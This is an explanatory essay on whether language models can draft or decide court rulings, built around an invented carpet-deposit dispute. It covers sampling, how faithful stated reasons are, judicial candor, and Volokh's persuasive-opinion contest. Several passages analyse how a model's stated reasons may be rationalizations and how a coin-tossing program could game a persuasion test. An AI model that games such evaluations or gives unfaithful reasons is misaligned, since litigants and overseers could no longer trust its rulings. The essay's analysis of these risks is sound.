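# Reasons, appeal and responsibility when AI decides legal cases

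## How courts give reasons and how a language model writes a ruling

A court that decides a dispute usually has to give reasons. In most legal systems, the judge sets them out in a written opinion (called a judgment in some countries), the losing side can ask a higher court to review the decision, and the judge is a public official who is accountable for how he or she does the job. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a passable opinion in a minute or two. Some judges already use them for drafting, and some scholars have asked whether a model could decide cases outright. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the reasons in a model's ruling are worth, whether an appeal can correct its mistakes, and who is responsible for them.

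### What an opinion contains

Law students learn to break legal reasoning into an issue, a rule, an application and a conclusion (IRAC). Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use this scheme to sort the difficulties that judges face. They note that it has no step for establishing the facts, although that takes up a large part of any trial, and that real legal argument is much messier.

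In an invented case, a tenant moves out of a flat, the landlord keeps the whole 1,200-dollar deposit, and the tenant sues to get it back. The lease allows deductions for damage beyond "fair wear and tear", meaning the ordinary deterioration that comes from living in a place. The carpet is both worn and stained.

An opinion in this case would begin with the facts about the tenancy, the lease and the state of the carpet. The issue is whether the carpet's condition goes beyond fair wear and tear. The rule comes from the clause in the lease and any statute or earlier decision on deposits. In the application, which is the hardest part, the judge has to explain how the rule applies to this particular carpet. The result is an order that the landlord pay back all, part or none of the 1,200 dollars.

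A judge cannot decline to answer. Linna and Linna note that a modern judge may not use the old formula *non liquet*, "it is not clear", even where the law has a gap. The judge must still reach a result when applying a phrase as loose as "fair wear and tear". The evidence may also be incomplete. If nobody photographed the carpet on the day the tenant moved in, the court may never learn whether the stain was already there. It must then apply the burden of proof, the rule about which side loses when a fact stays uncertain.

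The first readers of an opinion are the parties, especially the one who lost. Appeal judges read it to look for mistakes. Other courts and lawyers read it to learn what the law is, and journalists and citizens can read it to check on the court. According to Linna and Linna, adjudication is legitimate only if the parties, through the appeal courts, and the public can examine every step.

In English-speaking legal systems, a court's reasons also help determine what its decision requires. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, observes that a court there combines its directive with its justification in a way that legislators and presidents do not. When an appeal court sends a case back "for proceedings consistent with this opinion", the lower court has to read the reasons to learn what it must do. The holding of a case, the part that binds later courts, likewise takes most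 of its content from the argument around it. Lawyers also expect the deciding court itself to give an adequate justification, and it helps little that a party or commentator could have supplied one.

In practice, courts don't always meet this ideal. They issue many orders without giving any reasons. In the United States, law clerks (junior lawyers who work for a judge) draft the vast majority of opinions, and judges were signing text written by others long before chatbots existed. Re compares a judge's office to a painter's studio, where the master directs the apprentices and then signs the canvas.

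### What an appeal is

An appeal is a request that a higher court review a decision and, if it finds a serious enough error, change the result or send the case back. In common-law countries such as the United States, the appeal judges normally hear no new witnesses. They work from the record (the documents, the transcript and the lower court's opinion) and decide whether the lower court got the law right and whether the evidence could support its findings. How far they defer to the first judge depends on the standard of review, which differs between questions of law and questions of fact. In many continental European systems, a first appeal can reopen the facts as well.

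Written reasons help the losing party identify errors to challenge on appeal. Suppose the judge in the deposit case wrote that a stain can never count as fair wear and tear. The tenant can point to that sentence, and the appeal court can hold that it misstates the law. If the judge had written only "judgment for the landlord", the tenant would have to guess what to challenge.

### How a language model produces a ruling

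A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Its developers tune these by training the model on enormous amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give good answers. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A judge or clerk supplies a prompt, such as the papers in the deposit case and an instruction to write an opinion. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A thousand-word opinion takes more than a thousand of these rounds.

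The pick usually involves chance. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

Here *T* is the "temperature", a setting that the user or the provider chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. For example, a draft might have reached the words "the stain amounts to", with only two possible continuations. At a temperature of 1, "damage" has a probability of 60% and "ordinary" (as in "ordinary wear") has 40%. Four runs in ten would therefore produce "ordinary", and in those runs the model would compute every later sentence from a text containing that word. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the split to about 69% and 31%. Close to zero, the software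 picks "damage" practically every time.

Real drafting is less stark, since the model chooses among many thousands of tokens and the earlier text may have made one of them all but certain. But chance still plays a part. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, explain to legal readers that identical prompts may give different results, and they regard this as a particular problem for courts, where consistency matters so much.

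Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In the deposit case, the model might write several pages of notes covering a possible argument for the tenant, then the wording of the lease again, then the strength of the landlord's reply. It generates these notes in the same way, token by token, and computes the final opinion from text that includes them. Depending on the product, the judge may see all of the notes, a summary or nothing. The notes and the reasons in the opinion are faithful if they match what actually produced the answer, which nobody can determine just by reading them.

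A clerk can ask the model to decide the deposit case and give reasons, or ask it for an opinion in the landlord's favour. The model uses the same process to write both opinions, and they can have the same format and measured tone. Someone who has only the finished opinion may be unable to tell which instruction the clerk gave.

Language models have two weaknesses that matter for rulings. They sometimes produce "hallucinations", plausible but false statements, including citations to cases that do not exist. Lawyers have filed many briefs with such citations, and Ferrari and colleagues point to a Georgia trial court whose order relied on non-existent case law. The other weakness is in establishing the facts of a case. Linna and Linna argue that further training on legal texts does not help a model work out whether someone was in a particular place at a particular time. Such training would not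 reveal how old a stain is either. A human judge with thin evidence is not much better off, but can at least question the tenant and judge whether the answers are believable.

### AI-drafted and AI-rendered rulings

An AI-drafted ruling is a decision that a model wrote, in whole or in part, and a human judge adopted. The ruling in the deposit case would be AI-drafted if the judge heard both sides, concluded that the landlord may keep the money and had a model write up that conclusion. In an AI-rendered ruling, the model's output determines the outcome without any human judgment. This would happen if a court's website collected the two sides' documents, ran them through a model and issued the output as a binding judgment.

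A ruling can be AI-rendered even if a judge signs it, as when the judge asks a model who should win and signs the reply unread. There is also a wide middle ground, where the judge reads a draft that already contains a result, finds it convincing and approves it. Re thinks that many objections to AI judges shrink or disappear once a human is involved, because the decision then has a clearer claim to political legitimacy and comes from someone capable of empathy who lives in the society concerned. That seems right, but it assumes that the human has time to judge. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the average judge in Brazil closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day, in addition to issuing interim orders.

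### Use in courts

The best US figures on judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. According to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, less than 5% used AI to inform or make decisions, or to edit and draft documents. The judges reported their own use, and Jaitley and colleagues warn that interest in AI, or discomfort about admitting to using it, may have affected who replied.

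AI drafting has probably spread somewhat since then. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges exploring AI for jury instructions and procedural histories, the part of an opinion that recounts how the case reached the court. In October 2025 it emerged that two federal trial judges' offices had used generative AI on court orders that turned out to contain errors. The federal judiciary had advised judges that July to check whatever AI writes and not to delegate core judicial functions to it. Further guidance may follow within the next year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

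Some American uses of AI fit neither category neatly. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT and other models whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping". He concluded in a separate opinion that judges should be able to use such models alongside dictionaries to work out what ordinary words mean. A judge could ask a model a similar question about "fair wear and tear" and still personally decide the case and write the ruling.

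Brazil has gone further and officially uses AI to help draft rulings. Its courts had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, and several have built their own generative systems. Ferrari and colleagues describe ASSIS, which judges of the Rio de Janeiro state court can ask for a draft decision based on the case file and earlier rulings; Logos, which helps prepare draft rulings at the Superior Court of Justice; and MARIA, which drafts summaries and headnotes for the Supreme Court. A March 2025 resolution from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, requires a human to review AI-generated text before it enters a decision. It also bars judges from basing a ruling on AI output alone or asking a generative model what they should decide. Ferrari, a federal judge, sat on the group that drafted the resolution, so the account draws on inside knowledge but may be optimistic.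 It does not establish how closely busy judges read their drafts.

Since well before ChatGPT, Chinese courts have used software that finds similar past cases, suggests outcomes and drafts judgments. A "robojudge" in Hangzhou also reportedly decides some e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes, which would mean AI is already issuing rulings in a working court. These reports call for caution, because Ferrari and colleagues take them from a news outlet and a law review article and say it is unclear how far AI assists Chinese decisions overall. They also relay an account of FaXin, a national legal model that China's Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024. According to that account, the system alerts supervisors whenever a judge departs from its recommendation, and the record feeds into the judge's performance review. The judge still formally decides the case, but has a personal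 reason to follow the recommendation.

The clearest examples of AI deciding cases come from outside the courts. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a popular language model on cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model worked under nearly identical conditions, and its decisions had no effect on real litigants.

### Two opinions on one carpet

A competent opinion for the tenant in the deposit case is easy to sketch. Carpets wear out, and tenants occasionally spill things. The parties agreed that the landlord would bear the cost of ordinary living, which includes a stain on an already worn carpet. Because the landlord wants to keep the money, the landlord should have to prove that the tenant caused something worse, and has not. The tenant recovers 1,200 dollars.

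The opinion for the landlord is no harder to write. "Wear" describes what feet and furniture do to a carpet over the years. A stain comes from a particular accident, which a careful tenant would have prevented or cleaned up. The clause would have little effect if it did not cover such marks. The tenant had the flat to himself, so he is best placed to explain the stain, and he has not done so. The landlord therefore keeps the deposit.

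Both sketches quote the lease correctly and contain facts, a rule, an application and a result. They differ on what "wear" means and who must prove where the stain came from, and a model could expand either into several polished pages. Re predicts that readers will come to know that AI-written opinions in general could support virtually any conclusion in a contested case. This prediction covers only contested cases. If the tenant had admitted to burning a hole in the carpet with an iron, an opinion that returned the full deposit would have to misread the lease or leave out the admission. Skilled lawyers have always been able to argue either side of a case like the stained carpet, but they charge for it, and few would do so at length in a dispute over 1,200 dollars.

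## Explaining, justifying and rationalizing a decision

Suppose the judge in the deposit case finds for the tenant and writes that the landlord has not proved who caused the stain. This statement explains the ruling if the missing proof led the judge to it. It justifies the ruling if the law requires the landlord to prove the damage and the proof is in fact missing. It rationalizes the ruling if the judge had decided on another ground, such as dislike of the landlord, and then offered the missing proof as the basis.

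A single sentence can both explain and justify a decision. It can also both justify and rationalize one. A judge who rules against a landlord out of dislike may still find a reason that fully supports the ruling. However good that reason is, it is a rationalization, because the judge composed it for a decision already reached on other grounds. This meaning is broader than the everyday one, in which a rationalization is usually a poor excuse.

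### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers make a similar distinction for actions in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a normative reason as one that counts in favour of doing something, and a motivating reason as one for which a person actually does it. Its example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. Reducing child obesity is still just as good a reason for the tax, but it isn't why she introduced it.

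A person can also have a motivating reason to act without having a normative one. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, imagines someone jumping into a canal because of a mistaken belief. If the canal is frozen and the jumper has not noticed, there is even a strong normative reason against jumping, but it does not influence what the jumper does.

Some reasons explain an act without having motivated it. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so his false belief explains the killing. Similarly, a judge may misread a date and take an old carpet for a new one. In the opinion, the judge will mention that the carpet was new, but not the misreading, because the judge doesn't know about it. Even an honest opinion can therefore be an incomplete explanation of the decision.

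It is hard to say whether a language model has motivating reasons. On one influential view, anyone who acts for a reason must think something counts in favor of the act. Critics reply that animals and young children seem to act for reasons without thinking this. Either way, we can ask how faithfully a model's stated reasons reflect what led to its decision.

### Discovery and justification

Richard Wasserstrom brought a distinction of this kind into legal theory with *The Judicial Decision* (1961). He separated discovery, the process by which a judge arrives at a decision, from justification, the public defence of it. Silveira writes in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (2014) that Wasserstrom hoped to resolve a quarrel between formalists, who saw rulings as deductions from legal rules, and the American legal realists, who doubted that rules alone decide cases. Wasserstrom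 thought the formalists were describing justification while the realists were describing discovery.

His own standard for justification had two levels. A ruling must follow logically from a legal rule, and the rule itself must be desirable. In the deposit case, the judge might rely on the rule that a landlord who cannot show when a stain appeared must return the money. The judge would then have to defend that rule, perhaps by pointing out that landlords can easily photograph a flat before letting it. Neither level depends on the judge's state of mind.

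The separation means that showing a judge began with a hunch does not refute the opinion, since the reasons may still be sound. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick took the same view. Joseph Raz went further, holding that it matters only that people do what the reasons require, even if by chance.

How a judge reaches a decision may affect how well it is justified. Silveira discusses an arbitrator who had to decide which of two insurers should pay an injured woman. She had been opening the trunk of her car when a moving car hit the parked car next to it, which then hit her. The answer depended on whether she was an "occupant" of her car, and a tidy deduction could be written for either answer. The arbitrator compared the Insurance Act with a related agreement, consulted legal reference works and a dictionary, read earlier cases and checked the statutes of other Canadian provinces. He concluded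 that she was not an occupant. Silveira argues that this research made the decision better justified than the same conclusion would have been without it.

A thorough search for arguments is persuasive mainly because it makes it less likely that a stronger opposing argument has gone unnoticed. But readers usually have to trust that the search took place. Judicial opinions are full of remarks such as "having considered all the evidence", which describe how the judge reached the decision and are false if the judge did no such thing. A model can produce the same remark just because it is common in opinions.

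Discovery and justification also overlap in time. In another of Silveira's examples, John stays home from a party because he feels lazy, but tells his wife that they ought to save the cost of a babysitter. The saving may be real, and John may have given in to his laziness only because he had this excuse. If so, the excuse helped to cause the decision. A judge may likewise favor the tenant from the start but be willing to change sides if the law forbids that result. Silveira concludes that judges who must justify their rulings in public have not finished deciding until they have reasons that others could accept. If so, many ordinary opinions are partly explanation and partly rationalization.

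### Reasons as commitments

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), Frederick Schauer argues that a reason is always more general than the result it supports. An order that the landlord pay this tenant 1,200 dollars applies to one dispute. If the reason given is that the landlord cannot show when the stain appeared, it can support the order only if the same failure would count against other landlords too. Anyone who gives that reason therefore commits, at least provisionally, to the same result in the next case that fits it. The judge may depart from it later, but then owes an explanation.

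Sherwin points out that common-law judges make general rules for the future whether they announce a rule outright or state reasons from which later outcomes can be deduced. A broad reason can cover cases its author did not intend. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* retells a 1958 example by Lon Fuller, in which a park bans vehicles and local patriots want to put a working wartime truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. Similarly, a judge who writes that stains are never ordinary wear may soon have to decide a case about a stain from the landlord's own leaking roof. Partly for this reason, *Setting precedents without making norms?* (Stevens 2020) accepts that judges must give reasons but denies that they must always formulate a precise general norm. The drawback of a vaguer reason is that it commits the judge to less.

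Suppose a model decides deposit cases and keeps no memory between them. On Monday it writes that the landlord must prove when a stain appeared. On Tuesday it receives another tenant's file, without Monday's opinion. It may well give the same reason again, since the same training shaped both answers. But this consistency isn't a commitment, because a thermostat is just as consistent. A commitment would require the model to follow Monday's reason on Tuesday or explain why not, and Monday's opinion has no influence on Tuesday's ruling.

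Human judges forget their old cases too, so memory inside the decision-maker cannot be essential. They rely on files, clerks and lawyers who find an earlier opinion and ask what is different this time. Similarly, a court could add the model's past deposit rulings to every prompt. The model could then apply the earlier reason or explain why the new case is different. But the court would choose which rulings to include, and it could leave them out next month.

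It makes more sense to treat the operator, rather than the model, as committed to the reasons in an opinion. Courts already stand by reasons that retired judges wrote, and a court could do the same when it replaces one model with another. A private arbitration company could promise consistency in its contracts. But an operator that publishes thousands of opinions without reading them would commit itself to thousands of general statements, some of which probably conflict. It would need people or software to compare new rulings with old ones, which would use up some of the time and money the model saved.

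### Judicial candor

Because the published reason and the real one can differ, judges have some choice about how much to reveal. The classic argument for openness is David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987). According to Fallon's *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), Shapiro starts from everyone's interest in not being deceived, which is even stronger when the speaker is an official with coercive power. Shapiro also argued that candor restrains judges and reduces public cynicism. He defends a fairly narrow duty. Judges must not write what they do not believe or mislead by omission, but they need not report every thought.

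*Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) distinguishes sincerity from disclosure. A sincere speaker believes what he or she intentionally says, but may leave much unsaid. Schwartzman imagines an appeal judge who sees two sufficient reasons for a result and much prefers one of them. The two other judges on the panel reject that reason and accept the other, so he writes a unanimous opinion based on the reason they all accept. He is sincere because he believes that the published reason is sufficient. He is also candid if candor only means not misleading people, but not if it means revealing everything relevant.

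Some opponents of strict candor say that courts must sometimes hide their real grounds to keep the public's respect, or to get people to obey a controversial ruling. Others fear that open doubt makes the law less clear, or that judges on a panel could never agree if they each had to publish all their reasons. Fallon gives the example of *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which Justice Brennan wanted the US Supreme Court to apply its strictest test to laws that treat men and women differently, but could not find five votes. He settled for an intermediate test, never described it as a compromise, and the test has lasted. Fallon also suggests that full disclosure in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, would probably have required nine opinions, many of them very long.

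The realists had urged judges to recognize and disclose their motives. In *Beyond Candor*, Altman (1990) objects to the self-examination this involves but not to honesty. Altman argues that judges who wrongly believe that the law settles almost every case may show more restraint because of that belief, and would lose the belief if they examined themselves too closely. Their accounts of their own decisions would be sincere but inaccurate. In *Way Beyond Candor*, Heriot (1991) asks whether this theory leads to its own rejection, and contrasts it with the orthodox view that judges do better work when they are honest with the public and themselves.

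Many of these arguments, on both sides, rest on guesses about consequences. Schwartzman therefore defends sincerity on another ground. The state backs a court's order with force, so the people subject to it must be able to examine the court's reasons. An insincere opinion gives them something other than the court's actual reasons. Fallon distinguishes what judges must do from what they should aim for. They must believe their arguments, avoid deliberate deception, and try to show how they could think their reasons adequate. Ideally, they would also disclose the moral and policy views that moved them, but failing to do so usually breaches no duty.

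Fallon's position fits the deposit case well. The best arguments for concealment concern panels and politically explosive cases, but here a single judge is deciding a dispute over 1,200 dollars and has no coalition to maintain. If the judge reads an AI draft, comes to believe its reasons and adopts it, the opinion is sincere on Schwartzman's definition. Full disclosure would also require the judge to mention the draft if it influenced the result.

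Schwartzman points out that a slip of the tongue is neither sincere nor insincere, because the speaker did not intend to say it. If a model has no beliefs or intentions, the definition implies the same about the whole opinion it writes to justify a ruling. Readers could not rely on the model's honesty, even though it would not be lying.

### Four judges and one deposit

To test the definitions, suppose a statute puts the burden of proof on the landlord, who has no evidence of the carpet's condition when the tenant moved in. Four judges each order the landlord to return the 1,200 dollars. The careful judge does so because the proof is missing. The prejudiced judge dislikes the landlord and decides on the spot, then writes an opinion about the missing proof. The mistaken judge believes a statute forbids all deductions for stains, and cites it, but no such statute exists. The last judge tosses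 a coin and writes the same opinion as the careful judge.

| Judge | Does the opinion explain the ruling? | Does it justify the ruling? | Is it a rationalization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prejudiced | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken | Yes | No | No |
| Coin-tossing | No | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four opinions could be identical word for word. Only the mistaken judge's opinion contains an error that the landlord can point to, although the order is right and a better opinion could have defended it.

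The judges would respond differently if the facts changed. Suppose the landlord found a photograph of a spotless carpet, dated the day the tenant moved in. The careful judge would have to reconsider. The prejudiced judge would look for another reason to rule against the landlord, the mistaken judge would still cite the imaginary statute, and the photograph would not affect the coin toss. Some researchers test models in a similar way, changing the input to see whether the answer and the stated reasons also change.

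Not everyone would condemn the prejudiced judge's opinion. In *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning*, Hageman argues that a judge who decides on non-legal grounds needs only a legal justification. The article discusses Chief Justice John Roberts, who voted to uphold a central part of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-care law. Some accounts suggest he did so out of concern for his own legacy and the Supreme Court's. Hageman's standard may be tolerable for a single ruling with a sound legal basis, but it is harder to accept over a series of cases, because a judge who dislikes landlords will drop the rule about missing proof when it favours a landlord.

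Silveira remarks that someone who comes to believe it is raining because of a coin flip may be right, but is not justified in believing it. In the same way, the law supports the order to return the deposit, but the judge who tossed a coin had no good basis for making it. Schwartzman argues that people bring arguments to court because they expect the judge to weigh them. If they had wanted a random answer, they could have tossed the coin themselves. Those who are in court against their will have even more reason to complain about a random decision.

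Chance in a model's output is different, because the probabilities depend on the case file. But in an evenly balanced case, the choice of one early word could still change the result.

Some evidence suggests that litigants value reasons highly. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. once offered parties an immediate decision if they would give up a written opinion. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge there, reported in 1985 that nobody had accepted in her nearly five years on the court. She wrote that the losing side in particular wanted to know why it had lost. Presumably they wanted the reasons that had actually decided the case, but the offer did not test that.

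## The persuasive-opinion test for AI judges

A court that wanted to issue rulings made by AI would need a way to tell whether a program judges well enough. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposed accepting an AI judge if its opinions persuade expert evaluators at least as often as human judges' opinions do. Volokh, an American law professor, wrote before ChatGPT existed and acknowledged that programs might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity. Models can now write such arguments, so a court could run the test.

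The proposal rests on four premises:

1. A system is good enough for a task if its output gives people what they need, however it produces that output.
2. The output is good enough if it is at least as good as that of the average human whom the system would replace.
3. An opinion that applies law to facts is good if it persuades expert readers that its result is right.
4. A court may let an assistant decide alone once its supervised work has proved reliable.

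If all four are true, a program whose opinions persuade as often as the average judge's should in principle be able to serve as a judge. Volokh adds that the court must be able to protect the program against hacking, and that the United States would have to amend its Constitution, which he reads as requiring human judges in the ordinary federal courts. He also says the program must write opinions, because nobody would trust it if it only announced results.

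### Output, average and persuasion

Volokh uses medicine to argue that we should judge AI by its output. He reasons that if a program diagnoses illnesses reliably, we should use it, whether or not we call it intelligent. He quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a patient can recover without knowing the doctor's reasons, while a court's reasons are part of what it produces. Volokh partly addresses this difference by requiring his AI judge to give reasons that support the result, though they need not describe how the program reached it.

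Volokh's "Ordinary Schlub Criterion" compares AI judges with average humans. Self-driving cars, for example, are useful once they match ordinary drivers, who make plenty of mistakes. The relevant average depends on the job. An AI candidate for the US Supreme Court should match experienced appeal judges, whereas a program for deposit disputes only has to match the judges who now hear them. But averages can hide how serious the mistakes are. Volokh notes that a courtroom interpreter who turns "I didn't do it" into "I did it" makes a much worse mistake than one who uses a clumsy phrase. Mistakes in rulings also vary in seriousness, and a simple count of persuaded evaluators would not record this.

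Volokh counts an opinion as persuasive if it leads the evaluator to agree that its result is legally correct. Admiring its craftsmanship isn't enough. The evaluator need not have disagreed at first, so an opinion in an easy case can persuade everyone. He prefers this measure to correctness because experts disagree about which rulings are correct, and a single expert may find several defensible. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, treats persuasiveness as an alternative to accuracy and looks for ways to measure accuracy, such as how well a program's decisions match those of appeal judges.

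### From drafting to deciding

Volokh wants courts to introduce AI in stages, starting with interpreting for witnesses, followed by programs that write briefs for lawyers and programs that draft opinions on a judge's instructions. Businesses have good reason to pay for brief-writing software, and he expects that courts could adapt it cheaply. At the next stage, the program also recommends a result, as some human staff attorneys do. If judges almost never have to revise its drafts, and independent evaluators also rate its opinions highly, he would let it decide cases alone.

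He compares this step to a law firm making an associate a partner. The firm stops checking every piece of work and relies on one overall evaluation. The court would save money and avoid some human prejudices, such as a judge's fondness for certain lawyers or wish to please voters. Arbitration could come first, because parties to a contract can agree to an AI arbitrator. For example, a consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases with acceptable results, and endorse the program if it reached those results.

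A program's good record at drafting is weak evidence if judges don't read its drafts carefully. A Brazilian judge who closes more than eight cases a day may approve a draft because there is no time to write another. Even if a careful judge changes only one draft in 200, nobody would catch that error once the program was promoted to deciding cases itself. Law firms accept that risk with new partners, but a partner handles far fewer matters than a program that might decide every deposit case in a state.

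### How the program would choose a result

A program that drafts opinions on instruction is told who should win, but one that recommends a result needs a way to choose it. The simplest method leaves the choice to the judge, who asks for one opinion per possible outcome, reads them all and adopts the persuasive one. Volokh then suggests automating the comparison, reasoning that a program that can write persuasive opinions can probably also estimate fairly accurately how persuasive each one is.

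He states the rule in symbols. Let *R* be the set of possible results in a case, *M*(*r*) the most persuasive opinion for a result *r*, and *P*(*o*) the persuasiveness of an opinion *o* to a particular group of evaluators. The program chooses a result *a* in *R* such that

*P*(*M*(*a*)) ≥ *P*(*M*(*b*)) for every *b* in *R*

and issues *M*(*a*) as its opinion. In words, it writes the best opinion it can for each result, then picks the result whose best opinion is the most persuasive.

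In the deposit case, suppose the only possible results are that the tenant recovers the 1,200 dollars or the landlord keeps it. The program writes the strongest opinion it can for each result. It estimates that the opinion for the tenant would persuade 72% of evaluators and the opinion for the landlord 69%, so the tenant wins.

The two scores add up to more than 1 because they describe separate readings. If they are accurate, at least 41% of evaluators would agree with whichever of the two opinions they were given (0.72 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.41). The program's choice of which opinion to show those evaluators determines which one they agree with.

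A gap of 0.03 is also small compared with the likely errors in such estimates. Suppose the two scores have independent, normally distributed random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the program would rank the landlord's opinion higher about one time in three. Volokh's formula treats a lead of 0.03 the same as a lead of 0.60. A cautious court could set a minimum lead and send closer cases to a human judge, although those cases take judges the most time.

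This design does have an advantage for people without good lawyers. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out that judges should be open to the parties' arguments without simply following the more skilful advocate. A program that writes the best case for each side depends less on the parties' skill. It still depends on them for evidence, so it can't use a photograph that a tenant forgets to submit.

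### The Modified John Henry Test

Volokh proposes a contest to find out whether a program persuades as often as human judges. He names it after John Henry, a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, won and died from the effort. Volokh thinks the race had no practical point, because the railway could not hire a team of John Henrys. In his version, the program competes against average performers instead of a champion.

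The program and, say, ten human judges each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of perhaps ten experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. Volokh leaves open whether the panel should decide by a simple majority, a supermajority or some other rule.

Hiding the authors' identities is essential, because if panel members knew which opinions came from the program, their votes would partly reflect what they think of AI. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated legal documents labeled as written by either a human or an AI. They generally preferred a longer version of the document to a shorter one, but they rated the longer version labeled AI lower than the shorter version labeled human.

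Suppose a court runs the contest with one AI, ten judges, ten cases and ten evaluators. Each evaluator votes on whether each opinion persuaded them. The AI's ten opinions receive 100 votes, of which 64 are favourable. The judges' 100 opinions receive 1,000 votes, of which 610 are favourable. The AI therefore seems to have passed, by 64% to 61%.

With so few votes, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary if the court repeated the contest, is

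√(0.64 × 0.36 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 1,000) ≈ 0.050

or about five points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 points worse than the humans to 13 points better. The contest therefore cannot show that the AI is better than the average judge, or rule out that it is noticeably worse.

A standard error of five points is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the votes are independent, and ten people who read the same weak opinion will tend to reject it together. Even if the votes were independent, reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 113 opinions from the AI and from each of the ten judges. That is a lot of work for human contestants, although a developer could spread the cost over many courts. The organizers would also have to decide in advance how to treat an uncertain result. They could pass any program with a higher average than the humans,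 or require evidence that it is at most, say, five points worse. The AI in this example would pass by the first standard and fail by the second.

The choice of cases matters just as much, because a contest made up entirely of hard cases could promote a program that doesn't choose between the parties on the merits. In a run of cases like the deposit dispute, where the best opinions for the two sides score 0.72 and 0.69, a program that writes superbly but picks the winner by tossing a coin would persuade about 70.5% of the time and easily beat the judges' 61%. In lopsided cases, where the right side's best opinion scores 0.95 and the wrong side's only 0.10, it would persuade just 52.5% of the time and fail.

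Organizers therefore need both easy and hard cases, and a way to tell them apart. Suttle and Lillis identify hard questions by looking for appeals in which at least one judge dissented, since a dissent means that competent experts disagreed. They expect competent decision-makers to answer easy questions consistently, whatever the parties argue, so easy cases would expose the coin-tossing program.

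The closest real trial in law tested tutoring. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had 16 contract-law professors write short answers to questions that students might ask. The professors then chose the better answer from anonymous pairs. Reason's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* quotes the main results from a draft. Over 2,918 comparisons, answers from two Google models beat those from the professors' colleagues about 75% of the time on average. The professors marked 3.5% of the models' answers as likely to mislead students or hinder learning, compared with 12% of the human ones. Differences in length, clarity and other features of style explained only part of the models' lead.

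These results support Volokh's expectation that a program can match ordinary experts in a field without clear right answers. Sarath Sanga, a co-author, says in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) that the researchers wanted to know whether AI could meet the standard lawyers apply to each other's arguments, and that it did. But a reader can prefer one of two answers without being persuaded by it. A short reply to a student is also much easier to write than an opinion that must address a full record and two opposing parties.

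### Testing fact-finding against the truth

Volokh does not use persuasion to test how well a program finds facts. A persuasive opinion could easily be wrong about whether a stain was there when the tenant moved in. That question has a correct answer, whereas experts can reasonably disagree about whether the stain counts as "fair wear and tear".

For this part, he would give the program and several experienced judges recordings of live testimony, along with documents and summaries of forensic evidence. Some witnesses would be lying, some telling the truth and some mistaken. The organizers would know what happened, perhaps because decisive evidence came to light later or because they had held some back. In the deposit case, they might remove a dated photograph of the carpet from the file. They would then count how often each contestant reached the true answer.

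Volokh admits that such cases are not fully representative, since in many real disputes nobody learns the truth. He asks why anyone should trust the program less than humans in those disputes if it did as well as they did on the test. One possible reason is that the program and the humans may make mistakes in different kinds of cases. A program might do well when documents contradict a witness and badly when there is only the witness's word, and cases with decisive evidence may contain more documents than usual. The organizers could check for this by reporting results separately for each kind of evidence.

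### Whether a judge must follow rules

Some critics think no contest of this kind can show that a program is fit to judge. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagine that surgeons operate on the US Chief Justice after an attack and discover that he is a machine. In their story, the robot had graduated from Harvard Law School and taken part in landmark decisions without anyone suspecting. By Volokh's standard, it was a perfectly good judge, but Kerr and Mathen doubt that it was following the law at all.

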